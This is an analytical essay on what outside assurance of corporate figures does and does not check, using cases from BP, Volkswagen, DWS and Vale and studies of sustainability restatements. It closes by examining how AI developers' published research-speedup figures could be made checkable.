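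More hours narrow the interval, but slowly. The invented building firm's original 40 injuries in 10 million hours gave the same 0.8, with an interval of roughly 0.6 to 1.1. Estimating a rate of that size to within about 20% either way takes about 96 injuries, which means 24 million hours, or a year's work by 12,000 people. Viristar's *Limitations of Incident Rates As a Measure of Safety Performance* compares two organisations whose intervals run from 0.53 to 2.93 and from 0.57 to 1.42. The second interval lies inside the first, so their records give no good reason to call either organisation safer.

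*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* tests the same measure, the total recordable incident rate (TRIR), on a much larger scale, using 17 years of data and more than a trillion hours of work. It concludes that recordable injuries occur almost entirely at random and that the rate has no discernible association with deaths. The researchers advise against publishing the rate to several decimal places and consider it statistically invalid for comparing companies, projects or teams in nearly every practical case. Oguz Erkal and Hallowell (2023), in *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments*, add that nobody explicitly intended the rate for comparisons, although it has been the dominant indicator of safety performance for more than 50 years.

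SHP also cites contrary research on American mining, where a very large dataset showed that traditional injury measures did predict later levels of fatal events. The two findings conflict over deaths, perhaps partly because of the kind of industry studied. Neither is much help to a company with 2 injuries a year, because a pattern across a whole industry doesn't make a comparison between two small sites reliable.

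Assurance does not prevent this kind of error. An assurer could trace every clinic visit at the 250-person site, find exactly 2 recordable injuries, and give a correct positive opinion on the 0.8. That opinion covers only what happened that year. A reader who takes 0.8 as a measure of how dangerous the site is makes a further inference that nobody checked. Companies could help readers avoid this error by printing the injury count and the interval beside the rate. An AI developer that estimates a speedup from a handful of projects would likewise need to report the number of projects and the interval.

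### BP's injury rate before the Texas City explosion

The oil company BP had enough injuries that chance had little effect on its injury rate. Its published data, *RIF (Group)* (2005), show recordable injuries across the group falling from 1.42 per 200,000 hours in 1999 to 0.53 in 2004, a drop of 63%. At the 2004 rate, a workforce of 100,000 full-time people would have about 530 injuries a year, and chance would move that total by only about 9% either way.

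Part of the fall may have come from BP's decision to stop including work-related illnesses in the rate in 2003. A real improvement still seems likely, because the rate fell by 46% from 1999 to 2002 under the old definition and by 13% from 2003 to 2004 under the new one. It is unclear from the published rates how much of the drop from 0.77 in 2002 to 0.61 in 2003 came from the new definition rather than from fewer injuries. BP properly disclosed the change in a footnote, but a reader who looked only at the bars on the chart would have missed it.

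According to a summary by the UN Global Compact's *Sustainability Report 2003*, the accounting firm Ernst & Young reviewed BP's report for that year against AA1000, an assurance standard based on materiality, completeness and responsiveness to stakeholders. BP's report described in detail how its injury record had improved.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. BP's *Fatalities (Group)* lists fewer deaths, 11, for the entire company in all of 2004. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent inquiry into its safety oversight. According to the CSB, BP formed and funded one, led by former Secretary of State James Baker.

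The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, criticised BP for primarily using injury rates to measure process safety at its American refineries. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed alarms, which can lead to fires and explosions, whereas personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. The panel did not accuse BP of falsifying its injury rates and accepted that personal safety had improved significantly, but it found that relying on those rates to measure process safety had created "a false sense of confidence". It added that other companies had also used injury rates this way.

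Such rates barely reflect the risk of an explosion. If one refinery has a 5% chance of a major explosion each year and another has a 1% chance, the first still has a 77% chance of getting through five years without an explosion, compared with 95% for the second. Five years without an explosion are therefore weak evidence of which refinery is safer, while the injury rate at both rises and falls with minor injuries such as sprained ankles. The rate also gives a death the same weight as a cut that needs stitches, and it leaves out gas leaks that happen not to ignite. Injury rates and deaths can easily move in opposite directions. In 2003, BP's recordable rate fell while deaths across the group rose from 13 to 20, though that rise could be chance.

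BP had better information from some process safety measures it tracked at the refineries, but it apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated. Reports of incidents and near misses were probably incomplete. Staff also combined the data as they passed them up the company, so nobody at the level of the refining and marketing division formally received separate figures for each refinery. An average can hide a dangerous refinery even if every number in it is right.

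The panel also had concerns about BP's process safety audits, including the auditors' qualifications, the scope of their work, the reliance on BP's own staff and the limited review of what they found. The audits focused on whether the legally required management systems existed, and BP did not appear to use them to check whether those systems made the refineries safer. Some findings, especially overdue equipment inspections and tests, recurred in later audits, which suggested to the panel that BP had not dealt with the underlying causes.

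A standard assurance engagement on the injury rate would have changed little here, because the rate was probably about right and would have passed. The problem was relevance, meaning whether a figure helps its readers decide something. An injury rate can inform decisions about ladders and gloves, but it is nearly irrelevant to deciding whether a distillation tower is safe to start. Ernst & Young's review nominally covered materiality and completeness, so the reviewers had more opportunity to ask why a company that ran refineries said so much about injuries. But reviewing a report is a poor way to find what management itself has failed to see. Even with the advantage of starting after the explosion, the panel needed refinery visits, interviews, technical consultants and a survey of the workforce.

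The Baker Panel report recommended that BP track a set of process safety indicators, some measuring conditions before an accident, such as overdue inspections, and some measuring results. It also recommended that an independent monitor report to the board every year for at least five years.

### Volkswagen's report and the cars on the road

Volkswagen published its sustainability report for 2014 on 4 May 2015. In a release, it said it was making progress towards becoming the most sustainable car company in the world (*Volkswagen Group Publishes New Sustainability Report*, 3BL Media, 2015). A catalogue entry for the *Volkswagen AG 2014 Sustainability Report* indicates that it came with an independent limited assurance report. The sustainability report included a target to cut energy, water, carbon dioxide, solvent emissions and waste per vehicle by 25% between 2010 and 2018. It also estimated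 that suppliers, customers and other sources outside the company emitted 328,881,475 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

Four months later, on 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing illegal software in its diesel cars. The software used signals such as steering wheel position to recognise an official emissions test, and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs. Volkswagen soon said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

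Road tests, not a review of any report, exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, had commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to drive diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments attached to the exhaust. The engineers published their results in May 2014. When California's air regulator followed up, Volkswagen offered technical excuses and a recall. It admitted the cheating only when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next year's models.

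On the available evidence, this looks more like a gap in the assurance's scope than a failure of the assurance. The 25% target concerned production, where an assurer could check meters and invoices. The figure for customers' cars covered carbon dioxide, not the nitrogen oxides in the scandal. Volkswagen announced in November 2015 that the carbon dioxide values of some 800,000 cars might also be wrong, but a month later it narrowed this to small deviations in models that sold about 36,000 cars a year. The strongest fair criticism of the 328,881,475 tonnes is that nine digits are far too precise for an estimate that depends on how far customers will drive.

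Official laboratory tests measured nitrogen oxides from Volkswagen's diesel cars, but the company's engineers had installed software that recognised the tests and lowered emissions during them. The results were accurate but useless as evidence of emissions on the road. An assurer who compared a claim about clean diesels with the official certificates would have found complete agreement, and only a measurement that the software could not recognise would have shown the problem. Anyone who tests a company's product or process should therefore ask whether the company knows when and how the test will happen.

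Readers also gave the company more credit than any of these checks could justify. A limited conclusion on selected factory data was not evidence of how the company behaved towards regulators. Volkswagen's 2014 annual report said that analysts increasingly based their recommendations on companies' sustainability profiles, and that the company had again ranked very highly in the leading international ratings. Volkswagen lost its place in the Dow Jones Sustainability Indices in October 2015.

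The audit of the company's accounts could be misread in a similar way. According to Volkswagen's *Audit of the annual and consolidated financial statements*, PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) concluded for 2014 that the management board had taken the measures German law requires to detect early any risk to the company's existence. A year later, Volkswagen had to charge €16.2 billion to its accounts for the diesel affair. PwC had assessed whether the board had set up a detection system, and did not guarantee that the system would uncover what Volkswagen's own engineers were hiding.

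Another scope gap appears when one company relies on another's assurance. Škoda Auto, a Volkswagen subsidiary, said in one of its sustainability reports that it had not sought outside assurance because its data went into the group's report, which was assured. Suppose the group's assurer set materiality at 5% of total energy use and Škoda accounted for a tenth of the total. Škoda's figure could then be wrong by half before the error became material to the group. Assurers normally use lower thresholds for subsidiaries to guard against this, but their conclusion is still about the group.

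After the scandal, Volkswagen continued to use limited assurance, the lighter form. Its 2017 report (Volkswagen, 2018) describes a voluntary engagement in which PwC checked the nonfinancial report against reporting principles and legal requirements under ISAE 3000 (Revised). Such a check can be useful, but it doesn't include road tests of the cars.

### DWS and its "ESG integrated" assets

Investors increasingly wanted funds that took account of environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters. In its annual report for 2020, the German fund manager DWS, which Deutsche Bank controls, classed €459 billion of the €793 billion it managed as "ESG integrated". A year later, it reported €115 billion of ESG assets. Most of the fall came from adopting a stricter definition, not from clients withdrawing money.

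"ESG integrated" was DWS's own label, and it meant roughly that the people choosing investments considered ESG information along with everything else. It did not require them to avoid oil companies or favour wind farms, though many readers would have taken it to mean that the money was in sustainable investments. The larger total might have been accurate if the analyst only needed to have ESG ratings available, but if ESG information had to change what the fund bought, the true figure could have been far smaller, and probably nobody could have worked it out.

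Desiree Fixler, DWS's head of sustainability until it dismissed her in March 2021, told journalists that the firm was exaggerating how much it used ESG criteria. DWS denied this. American and German authorities began investigating, and Arnold & Porter (*ESG, Whistleblowing, and Compliance Programs*, 2023) was already advising clients about the case that September.

Two years later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment firms, settled with DWS's US subsidiary. The SEC's announcement, *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023), covered two cases, one on anti-money laundering and one on ESG. The law firm Peters & Peters attributes $19 million of the $25 million to the ESG case, which covered August 2018 to late 2021. An article on JD Supra calls this the largest penalty for ESG greenwashing any asset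 manager had faced, and quotes the SEC's finding that the firm "failed to adequately implement certain provisions of its global ESG integration policy". According to an NYU case summary, the SEC also found that the firm lacked policies and procedures reasonably designed to prevent such misstatements.

DWS read the order more favourably. In its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements*, DWS stressed that the SEC had found no intent to defraud and no misstatements in the firm's financial disclosures or fund prospectuses. DWS said the SEC had not found that staff were failing to integrate ESG factors, only that the firm lacked processes to show that staff consistently documented this work.

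Whether analysts at DWS read the ESG ratings matters a good deal in deciding if anyone committed fraud. It matters less to an assurer, because a practice that leaves no consistent record cannot support a published total. Even if every analyst had read the ratings conscientiously, an outsider would have had only their word for it. The right response to the €459 billion figure would have been to decline the engagement, or to disclaim a conclusion if the assurer discovered the lack of records after accepting.

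Frankfurt prosecutors reached a harsher conclusion about DWS than the firm had drawn from the American order. Police searched its offices in May 2022, and in April 2025 the prosecutors fined DWS €25 million for negligent supervision. They found that advertising claims, such as DWS being a "leader" in ESG, did not match reality. DWS accepted the fine.

The SEC found DWS's own control inadequate, so the case should not be presented as an assurer's failure. German law at the time required a company's auditor to confirm that the company had published nonfinancial information, but left any check of the content voluntary. Still, an outside assurer would face the same problem with any label that a company defines for itself, because the company can change the total by changing the definition. An AI developer that decides what it means for an AI system to "lead" a piece of research could likewise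 multiply its total, or cut it to a quarter, without any change in the work.

### The certified dam at Brumadinho

Vale, one of the world's largest iron ore producers, stored wet mining waste behind a dam at Brumadinho, Brazil. Brazilian law required an engineer to declare periodically whether such dams were stable. The Brazilian arm of TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, examined the dam and signed declarations in June and September 2018 that it was stable. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing 270 people.

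Engineers judge a dam partly by its factor of safety, which is the strength of the material divided by the load trying to make it slide:

factor of safety = available strength / strength needed to stay in place

At a factor of safety of 1.0, the dam is on the point of failing. A higher factor leaves more room for mistakes about the soil, which engineers can sample in only a few places. TÜV SÜD's 2018 review put the factor at 1.09 for the most worrying type of failure, in which wet material suddenly loses its strength. If the engineers had overestimated that strength by 9%, the dam had no margin left. Experts whom Vale had convened recommended a minimum of 1.3, but TÜV SÜD passed the dam using a minimum of 1.05.

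The choice of threshold therefore decided the outcome, and the evidence suggests that commercial pressure affected the choice. An engineer at another consultancy told Brazilian investigators that her firm had calculated a similar factor, considered it too low, and lost the work. One of the TÜV SÜD engineers told police he had felt pressure from Vale to sign. TÜV SÜD depended on Vale for its fees while judging Vale's dam. In January 2020, Minas Gerais state prosecutors charged 16 people from the two companies with homicide. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility.

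The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) became involved because Vale sold securities to American investors. In an April 2022 complaint, the SEC alleged that Vale had manipulated several dam safety audits from 2016 onwards, obtained numerous fraudulent stability certificates, and known for years that the dam fell short of international standards. Vale had assured investors in its sustainability reports that it followed the strictest international practices and that 100% of its dams were certified stable. Vale agreed to pay $55.9 million to settle the charges (SEC, *Brazilian Mining Company to Pay $55.9 Million to Settle Charges*, 2023). It did not admit or deny them (Claims Journal, *Brazilian Miner Vale to Pay $56 Million Over U.S. Regulator Dam Safety*, 2023), so no court tested the SEC's account of what Vale knew.

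The figure of 100% may have been literally correct, but it left out most of the useful information. An assurer who asked for a certificate for every dam might have received a full set and found no misstatement. A dam with a safety factor of 1.09 was declared stable, just as one with a factor of 2 would have been, and the percentage showed only what share of dams had such a declaration. A reader of the sustainability report could not tell that one declaration was marginal and depended on a threshold well below the one other experts recommended.

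An assurer has a duty to consider an outside specialist's objectivity, so it should ask who chose the specialist, what else the company pays them for, and whether someone else had refused to sign. Because the dam stood above a workers' canteen, an assurer who got troubling answers would have needed to check the calculation or hire an engineer who could.

### Failed checks and claims outside their scope

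The five cases are evidence of what outside checks leave uncovered, and of how readily readers assume the checks cover everything. They are weaker evidence that assurance doesn't work, although people often cite scandals like these as proof of that. Such proof would require a case where an assurer examined a false figure and gave it a clean conclusion, and none of the five clearly fits. Brumadinho comes closest, but the stability declaration was an engineer's certification under Brazilian dam rules, and it had no published levels of depth comparable to limited or reasonable assurance.

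A reader can tell the difference by writing down the false claim in one sentence and looking for it in the scope paragraph of the assurance report. For example, no assurer of factory energy data has examined the claim that Volkswagen's diesels meet the nitrogen oxide limits on the road. If the scope paragraph does include the claim, the reader can then check the summary of procedures.

Even when the scope is narrow, ISAE 3000 requires assurers to read the other information published in the same document and respond if it is materially inconsistent with what they examined or know. They must also refuse a scope that the company chose to make itself look good. Neither rule would have exposed secret software, but either might give an assurer grounds to object when a company publishes one well-tested number alongside grand claims that were not tested.

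Sometimes more than one step failed. The table gives the one that mattered most first.

| Case | What misled readers | Outside check | Step that failed | Did the check cover the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw Group | Injury rates based on more than 80 misrecorded injuries | None known before TVA paid the bonuses | Evidence: the rate depended on a register kept by an interested party | No check to cover it |
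| BP | A falling injury rate, taken as a sign that refineries were safe from explosions | Ernst & Young's review of the 2003 report | Reading, then criteria: the rate was a poor measure of process safety | It covered the report, but not the safety of the refineries |
| Volkswagen | Diesel cars that met nitrogen oxide limits only during tests | Limited assurance on the sustainability report; official laboratory tests of the cars | Scope for the assurance; evidence for the laboratory tests | Assurance no, laboratory tests yes |
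| DWS | €459 billion of assets under the firm's own "ESG integrated" label | The law required no outside check of the content | Criteria, then evidence: a loose definition and inconsistent records | No required check to cover it |
| Vale | A dam certified stable with a thin safety margin, within a reported 100% | TÜV SÜD's stability declarations | Independence, then criteria: a dependent certifier applied a low threshold | Yes |

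## Whether assurance makes reported figures more accurate

Scandals can't show how often outside checks work, because they come to light only when something has gone badly wrong. To find out, researchers compare large numbers of companies that buy assurance with companies that don't. The main difficulty is that nobody has the correct figures, such as a company's true emissions, to compare with the published ones.

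Most studies therefore count restatements. A company restates a figure when it publishes a revised version of a number it reported earlier. It may do this because the original was wrong, or because it has adopted a new method and recalculated earlier years to keep them comparable with later ones.

### Why assured companies restate more often

Three large studies found that companies with assurance restate more often than those without it. Ballou and three co-authors (*Sustainability assurance's link to reporting quality*, Journal of Accountancy, 2019) summarised their research on reports that the accounting firm KPMG surveyed in 2011 and 2013. Michelon, Patten and Romi (*Creating Legitimacy for Sustainability Assurance Practices*, 2018) used software to search American companies' reports for words such as "restated" and "corrected", then collected the details by hand. Pinnuck, Ranasinghe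 and colleagues (*Restatement of CSR Reports*, 2020) had two people independently read the corporate social responsibility (CSR) reports of some of the world's largest companies.

| Study | Reports | Share restated | Share assured | Odds of restating with assurance, relative to none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballou and colleagues | 2,339 from 42 countries | 20% | 36% | 1.87 for errors, 2.35 for updated methods |
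| Michelon and colleagues | 1,200 from S&P 500 companies, 2010–14 | 15% | 24% | 3.77 for errors, 1.72 for updated methods |
| Pinnuck and colleagues | 779 from 142 companies, 2006–13 | 37% | 82% | 1.93 for any restatement |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 2% of unassured reports corrected an error, an odds ratio of 1.87 would mean that about 3.7% of assured reports did. In the raw counts from the American study, about 34% of assured reports contained a restatement of some kind, compared with 9% of unassured reports.

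In financial accounting, people usually read a restatement as a sign that the audit failed. By that logic, these results would be bad news for assurers. But two things have to happen before a restatement appears: the company gets a figure wrong, and then someone finds the error and the company discloses it. Leaving aside changes of method:

chance of a restatement = chance of an error × chance that someone finds it and the company discloses it

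Suppose an unassured company has a 30% chance of publishing a wrong figure and, if it does, a 20% chance of later finding and correcting it. It then has a 6% chance of restating the figure and a 24% chance of leaving an error uncorrected. An assured company might have a 20% chance of publishing a wrong figure and a 60% chance of correcting it. It would be twice as likely to restate the figure, at 12%, but would have only an 8% chance of leaving an error uncorrected.

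A badly run company could have the same 12% restatement rate. If it gets 60% of its figures wrong and finds a fifth of the errors, it restates 12% of its figures and leaves 48% wrong. Counting restatements can't distinguish the two companies, so the other details of the corrections matter.

Some of those details do suggest better checking. The Swiss flavour and fragrance maker Givaudan corrected its 2014 figures for energy, carbon dioxide and groundwater, and credited assurance work by the accounting firm EY with finding the mistakes. Pinnuck and colleagues found that when companies corrected errors, 56% of the changes made past performance look worse and 44% made it look better. The imbalance came mainly from social figures such as injuries. Among those, the odds that a correction fixed a flattering error rather than an unflattering one were about twelve times as high in assured reports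 as in unassured ones. This is what one would expect if assurers look hardest for exaggeration, although the estimate rests on at most about 130 corrections.

The median error correction was 8.1%, above the 5% that assurers often use as a starting point for judging whether an error is material. The researchers dropped nearly half of their initial reports because data on company characteristics were missing. Of the remaining reports, 82% had some form of assurance, which left few unassured ones for comparison. The link with assurance was only weakly statistically significant.

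Michelon and colleagues are more suspicious of assurers' motives. They argue that firms trying to build a market for assurance benefit when clients publish corrections, because each correction draws attention to a problem and to a provider who can solve it. Some restatements in their sample changed a figure by only 0.02%, and the odds of a report containing a change under 5% were 2.8 times higher with assurance. Assurance providers whose clients had restated were also more likely to gain clients the following year. The corrections may still be right, but a correction of 0.02% is of no use to a reader, and a study that counts it as an improvement in quality will overstate what assurance achieves.

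If assurance prevents errors as well as finding them, restatements should become rarer as an engagement continues, but the studies disagree on whether they do. Ballou and colleagues found that accounting firms, but not other assurers, made errors less likely to recur. In the American sample, however, restatements were associated with continuing engagements as well as new ones, and 49% of the restating companies in the global sample restated figures in at least four of the eight years. Companies were adding new figures and changing methods throughout this period, so some may have been making new errors as fast as they corrected old ones.

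### Comparing emissions with an outside estimate

Another approach is to predict what a company should have reported. *Carbon Accounting Quality* (Gipper, Sequeira and Shi, 2024) uses a model to predict a company's carbon emissions from its industry and how much it produces, and treats a reported figure as better the closer it is to the prediction. For a cement maker, the model would estimate how much carbon dioxide a cement company with that output would emit.

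Gelfand (2024) reports in *New Data on the Quality of ESG Audits Catches Regulators’ Attention* that assured figures came closer to the prediction, with an improvement of 26% for emissions from companies' own operations and 34% for emissions from the energy they bought. The researchers also found improvement on two survey-based measures of quality. They attribute the improvements to assurers finding faults in companies' carbon accounting systems, after which the companies left out fewer sources and corrected past errors.

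The 26% measures how much closer reported figures came to a model's estimates, and the model can be wrong. A cement maker with unusually clean kilns would be rated inaccurate even if its figure were exact. An assurer who queries every unusual number might also push companies towards reporting typical ones. The measure is still more informative than a count of restatements, because it can reveal errors that nobody corrected.

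The comparison also depends on having an outside quantity that predicts the reported figure reasonably well, such as output for emissions. An AI developer's research speedup has no obvious equivalent, so a researcher would struggle to test whether assured speedup figures are more accurate.

Berg, Oliver Huidobro and Rigobon (2024), in *On the Importance of Assurance in Carbon Accounting*, compared nearly 20,000 yearly figures that listed companies reported between 2016 and 2021 for emissions from their own operations. After adjusting for company size, industry, country and other factors, they found that companies with assurance reported 13.7% more emissions than those without. They suggest that unassured companies may choose favourable assumptions or leave sources out.

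This is plausible, but the evidence from restatements doesn't fully fit it, because the environmental errors corrected in the global sample did not tend to flatter the companies. Both results could be right if the companies that understate their emissions most never correct them. Alternatively, heavy emitters may face more pressure to get assurance, in which case their figures are higher because they emit more.

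In the same working paper, companies with assurance went on to cut their emissions relative to the size of their business by 3.3% a year. Checking a figure doesn't itself reduce emissions, so the companies that bought assurance were probably more serious about emissions to begin with, and they may have measured them more carefully too.

### Companies that choose to be checked

When companies decide for themselves whether to buy assurance, a difference in accuracy between those that buy it and those that don't may come from the assurance or from whatever led some companies to buy it. Researchers call this the selection problem. It can make assurance look more or less effective than it is, because a company with excellent records may buy assurance to show them off, while one that suspects its records are poor may buy it to get help.

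*ESG assurance in the United States* (Gipper, Ross and Shi, 2025) examines which S&P 500 companies bought assurance for their sustainability reports from 2010 to 2020. The share of reports with assurance rose from 16% to 46% over the decade. Gipper, Ross and Shi attribute the decision to buy assurance mainly to whether a company had adopted a reporting framework and what its peers were doing, and only in small part to the company traits that earlier research had emphasised.

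If companies bought assurance largely because their rivals had, they may not have been so different from other companies. Frameworks are a bigger problem for isolating the effect of assurance. Shi (2024) points out that frameworks refer to detailed measurement standards, which give assurers something definite to check against. The same standards could improve a company's figures before any assurer checks them.

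One common remedy is to match companies on measurable traits. Michelon and colleagues paired 186 assured reports with unassured ones from similar companies and still found a link between assurance and restatements. But matching can't account for differences researchers can't measure, such as having an environmental manager who is unusually conscientious and also likes being audited.

Comparing figures within a single company partly avoids this problem. Many companies have only part of their emissions assured, and Gipper and colleagues found that only the assured part improved. If conscientious management explained the improvement, both parts should have improved, so this is fairly good evidence that the checking itself matters. It is not conclusive, because a company may seek assurance only for a figure it already knows is sound. In the American restatement data, however, about a quarter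 of the assured reports with restatements corrected a figure that the assurance did not cover. The assurer's questions may have led staff to check other figures, or those companies might have made the corrections anyway.

### Mandates as a natural experiment

A legal mandate makes the effect of assurance easier to measure because companies no longer choose whether to get it. Researchers can compare the same companies before and after the law takes effect, which removes any differences between companies that stay constant over time. They can then subtract the change at similar companies in places without the mandate, which removes improvements that were happening everywhere.

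Suppose the figures companies report in one country are off by 20% on average before an assurance mandate and 12% after it. In a neighbouring country with no mandate, the average error falls from 20% to 17% over the same years. The error fell by 8 percentage points in the first country and 3 in the second, so the estimated effect of the mandate is 5 points. This assumes that without the mandate, both countries would have improved by the same amount.

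Gipper and colleagues found that the quality of carbon figures improved within the same companies after Italy, France and Spain made assurance mandatory. This is the best evidence so far that requiring assurance makes figures more accurate, because it doesn't depend on which companies volunteered.

It is less clear how much checking those laws caused. Xhindole (2025), in *An Examination of Assurance Practices on Carbon Emission Disclosures*, read assurance statements from large listed companies in Italy and Spain for 2021 to 2023 and described the assurance of emissions there as underdeveloped. A company could meet a general requirement to have its nonfinancial report assured without anyone checking its carbon figure closely. Either light checking was enough to improve the figures, or something else that came with the laws, such as more attention from management, accounted for part of the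 improvement.

The EU's newer sustainability reporting directive covers far more information, but its first year is a poor test of whether assurance improves accuracy. Companies started using new reporting standards and getting assurance at the same time, so a study of that year can't easily separate the two effects. There are also few companies without assurance to compare them with. *Fact finding on materiality disclosures in sustainability statements* (2025), by the EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA, drew on 91 companies from 23 member states, and all of them had assurance.

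The Netherlands does not provide a useful comparison with countries that had put the directive into national law. It had not yet done so, but according to the AFM, the Dutch financial markets regulator, almost all large listed Dutch companies prepared the new reports anyway, and audit firms gave assurance on them.

Assurers seldom objected to these first reports. PwC's *Insights from the first 100 CSRD reports* counted very few qualified conclusions. Accountancy Europe's *ESRS sustainability statements* (2025) lists reasons for qualifying a conclusion, such as omissions in supply chain emissions, insufficient data on a material topic, and reliance on unverified figures from third parties.

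Few qualifications could mean that the reports were good, that companies fixed the errors before publication, or that the assurers didn't check carefully. Someone has to inspect the assurers' files to find out which, and Ireland's audit regulator has started to do this. IAASA (2025) includes findings from its inspections of limited assurance engagements.

The first reports may later help show whether assurance makes figures more accurate. Some assurers noted that their work did not cover the prior-year figures, so the same report contains an assured figure and an unassured one for the same measure. If companies later correct the unassured figures more often or by larger amounts, that would suggest assurance improves accuracy, based on a comparison within the same company and measure.

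### Depth of work and type of assurer

The carbon study found a larger improvement when assurance was more thorough and covered more of the figures. This supports paying for more thorough assurance, but companies also choose how thorough it is and may order the more thorough kind for their best-kept records.

The labels on assurance reports are a poor guide to how thoroughly the figures were checked. Among the assured American reports that gave a level, 179 had limited assurance, 29 had reasonable assurance and 23 had "moderate" assurance. Michelon and colleagues found more restatements with limited and with reasonable assurance, but not with moderate. They also warn that consultants issued nearly all of the moderate and reasonable conclusions, and that these probably involved about as much work as a limited conclusion from an accountant. A researcher who sorts reports by label may therefore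 be comparing consultants with accountants rather than more thorough checks with less thorough ones.

The same assurers can also be less strict about nonfinancial figures than about financial ones. In an experiment by Moroney and Trotman (2016), which Michelon and colleagues describe, 82 audit managers from the four largest accounting firms were more likely to call an uncorrected difference of 6.6% material in a set of accounts than in a report on water use.

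Studying companies that a law moves from limited to reasonable assurance would provide better evidence than comparing companies by assurance label, because the company and its measures stay the same while the assurer does more work. Any error the assurer then finds in last year's figure is one the lighter check missed. Australia's phased schedule should make this possible, and because its largest companies go first, those that follow can serve as a comparison group. Researchers would have to watch for companies that improve their records a year early, since this would make the deeper work look less effective than it was.

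Some studies favour accountants as assurers, and others favour consultants. Ballou and colleagues found that accounting firms had about twice the odds of detecting errors as other assurers. That comparison depends on few cases, because only about 57 reports in the whole sample had restatements purely for errors. Two of the four researchers hold professorships named after EY and Deloitte, and their article encourages accountants to use the results to win clients, so independent confirmation is useful. *Choice of assurance provider and impact on quality of sustainability reporting*, by Bentley‐Goode, Simnett and colleagues, provides some. In its data from 32 countries, assurance by accounting firms was associated with more restatements and more changes in measures.

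The other two restatement studies found no such advantage. In the American sample, assurance was linked to error corrections equally strongly whether accountants or consultants provided it, but only assurance by consultants was linked to updated methods and very small changes. Pinnuck and colleagues found no difference between the four largest accounting firms and other assurance providers. The American result is limited because accountants assured only 64 of the 290 assured reports.

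Because the results are so mixed, the type of firm is a weak basis for choosing an assurer. A buyer would learn more by asking which records the assurer plans to inspect and whether anyone on the team has measured something similar before.

### What readers make of the two levels

An experiment could show whether readers understand the difference between limited and reasonable assurance, which company reports can't. A researcher could give bank lenders the same emissions figure, randomly assign half of them the limited wording and half the reasonable wording, and ask how likely the figure is to be wrong by more than 5%. If both groups gave similar answers, lenders would be trusting the limited wording more than the work behind it justifies.

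Each lender should see only one version, because lenders normally see a single report at work, and people who see both versions will notice the difference in wording and guess that it is supposed to matter. A third group could read the limited wording with a short list of what the assurer did not do. If this group were less confident than the lenders who read the limited wording alone, that would suggest those lenders had misunderstood it and that a list of omitted procedures would help.

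The distinction is often hard to draw from the documents. In the American sample, 59 of the 290 assured reports, about a fifth, didn't specify the level. The chemical company Dow explained in its 2013 report that "limited" under one standard meant the same as "moderate" under another, which few readers would have known. The word "assurance" also covers a range of practices. In the global sample, 82% of reports had some outside check, including reviews by panels of experts, but only 60% had a formal assurance engagement.

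Readers' understanding also affects which level of assurance companies buy. If a company's lenders treat both levels alike, it has little reason to pay more for the more thorough one unless a regulator or a well-informed customer asks for it.

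## Stating an AI research speedup so that it can be checked

Researchers comparing assured emissions figures with unassured ones have a standard unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, but AI research has none. Developers have begun to publish figures on how much AI contributes to their research, and they decide what to count. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on this subject as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. An assurer asked to check one of these figures would have to start with the criteria, but often nobody would have written any.

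### What developers have published

In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published figures on code, staff opinion and test results in *When AI builds itself*. In September, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added an index of how much research Claude carries out. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks.

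| Figure | Unit | Comparison | Who measured | Stated caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | Lines of code merged (accepted into the shared codebase) per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 2024 | Anthropic, from its code records | Almost certainly overstates the productivity gain |
| Over 80% | Share of merged code written by Claude, May 2026 | Low single digits before February 2025 | Anthropic, from its code records | Attribution has gaps, and the rest includes auto-generated code |
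| 4 times | Median self-estimate of output among 130 research staff, March 2026 | The same work without any AI models | The staff themselves, in a poll by Anthropic | True figure probably somewhat lower |
| 52 times | Running speed of a small training program, April 2026 | The program before Claude rewrote it | Anthropic, by timing the code | Depends on how much room the starting code leaves; not a real-world training speedup |
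| 26% | Share of AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 | Under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | No measured area is fully autonomous |
| "Automated research intern" | A system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled person a few days | A goal set in autumn 2025 | OpenAI | Overall progress probably won't keep pace with the separate measures |
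| 46% | Research tasks of two to four human hours that agents complete on their own, October 2026 | 23% in March | OpenAI, by estimate | Success varies widely with the kind of work |

Anthropic's article uses two baselines even for the seemingly simple code count, 2024 in the body and 2021–2025 in the opening. Lines of code per engineer were flat until 2024 and rose during 2025, so including 2025 would raise the baseline and lower the multiple.

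An assurer could also check the two code figures against each other. If engineers merge 8 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes at least 80% of it, the rest could be as much as 1.6 times the 2024 amount. That would be odd at a company where one employee reported writing no code for about five months. The gaps in attribution and the auto-generated code may explain it, but an assurer would want to see how much of the rest each accounts for.

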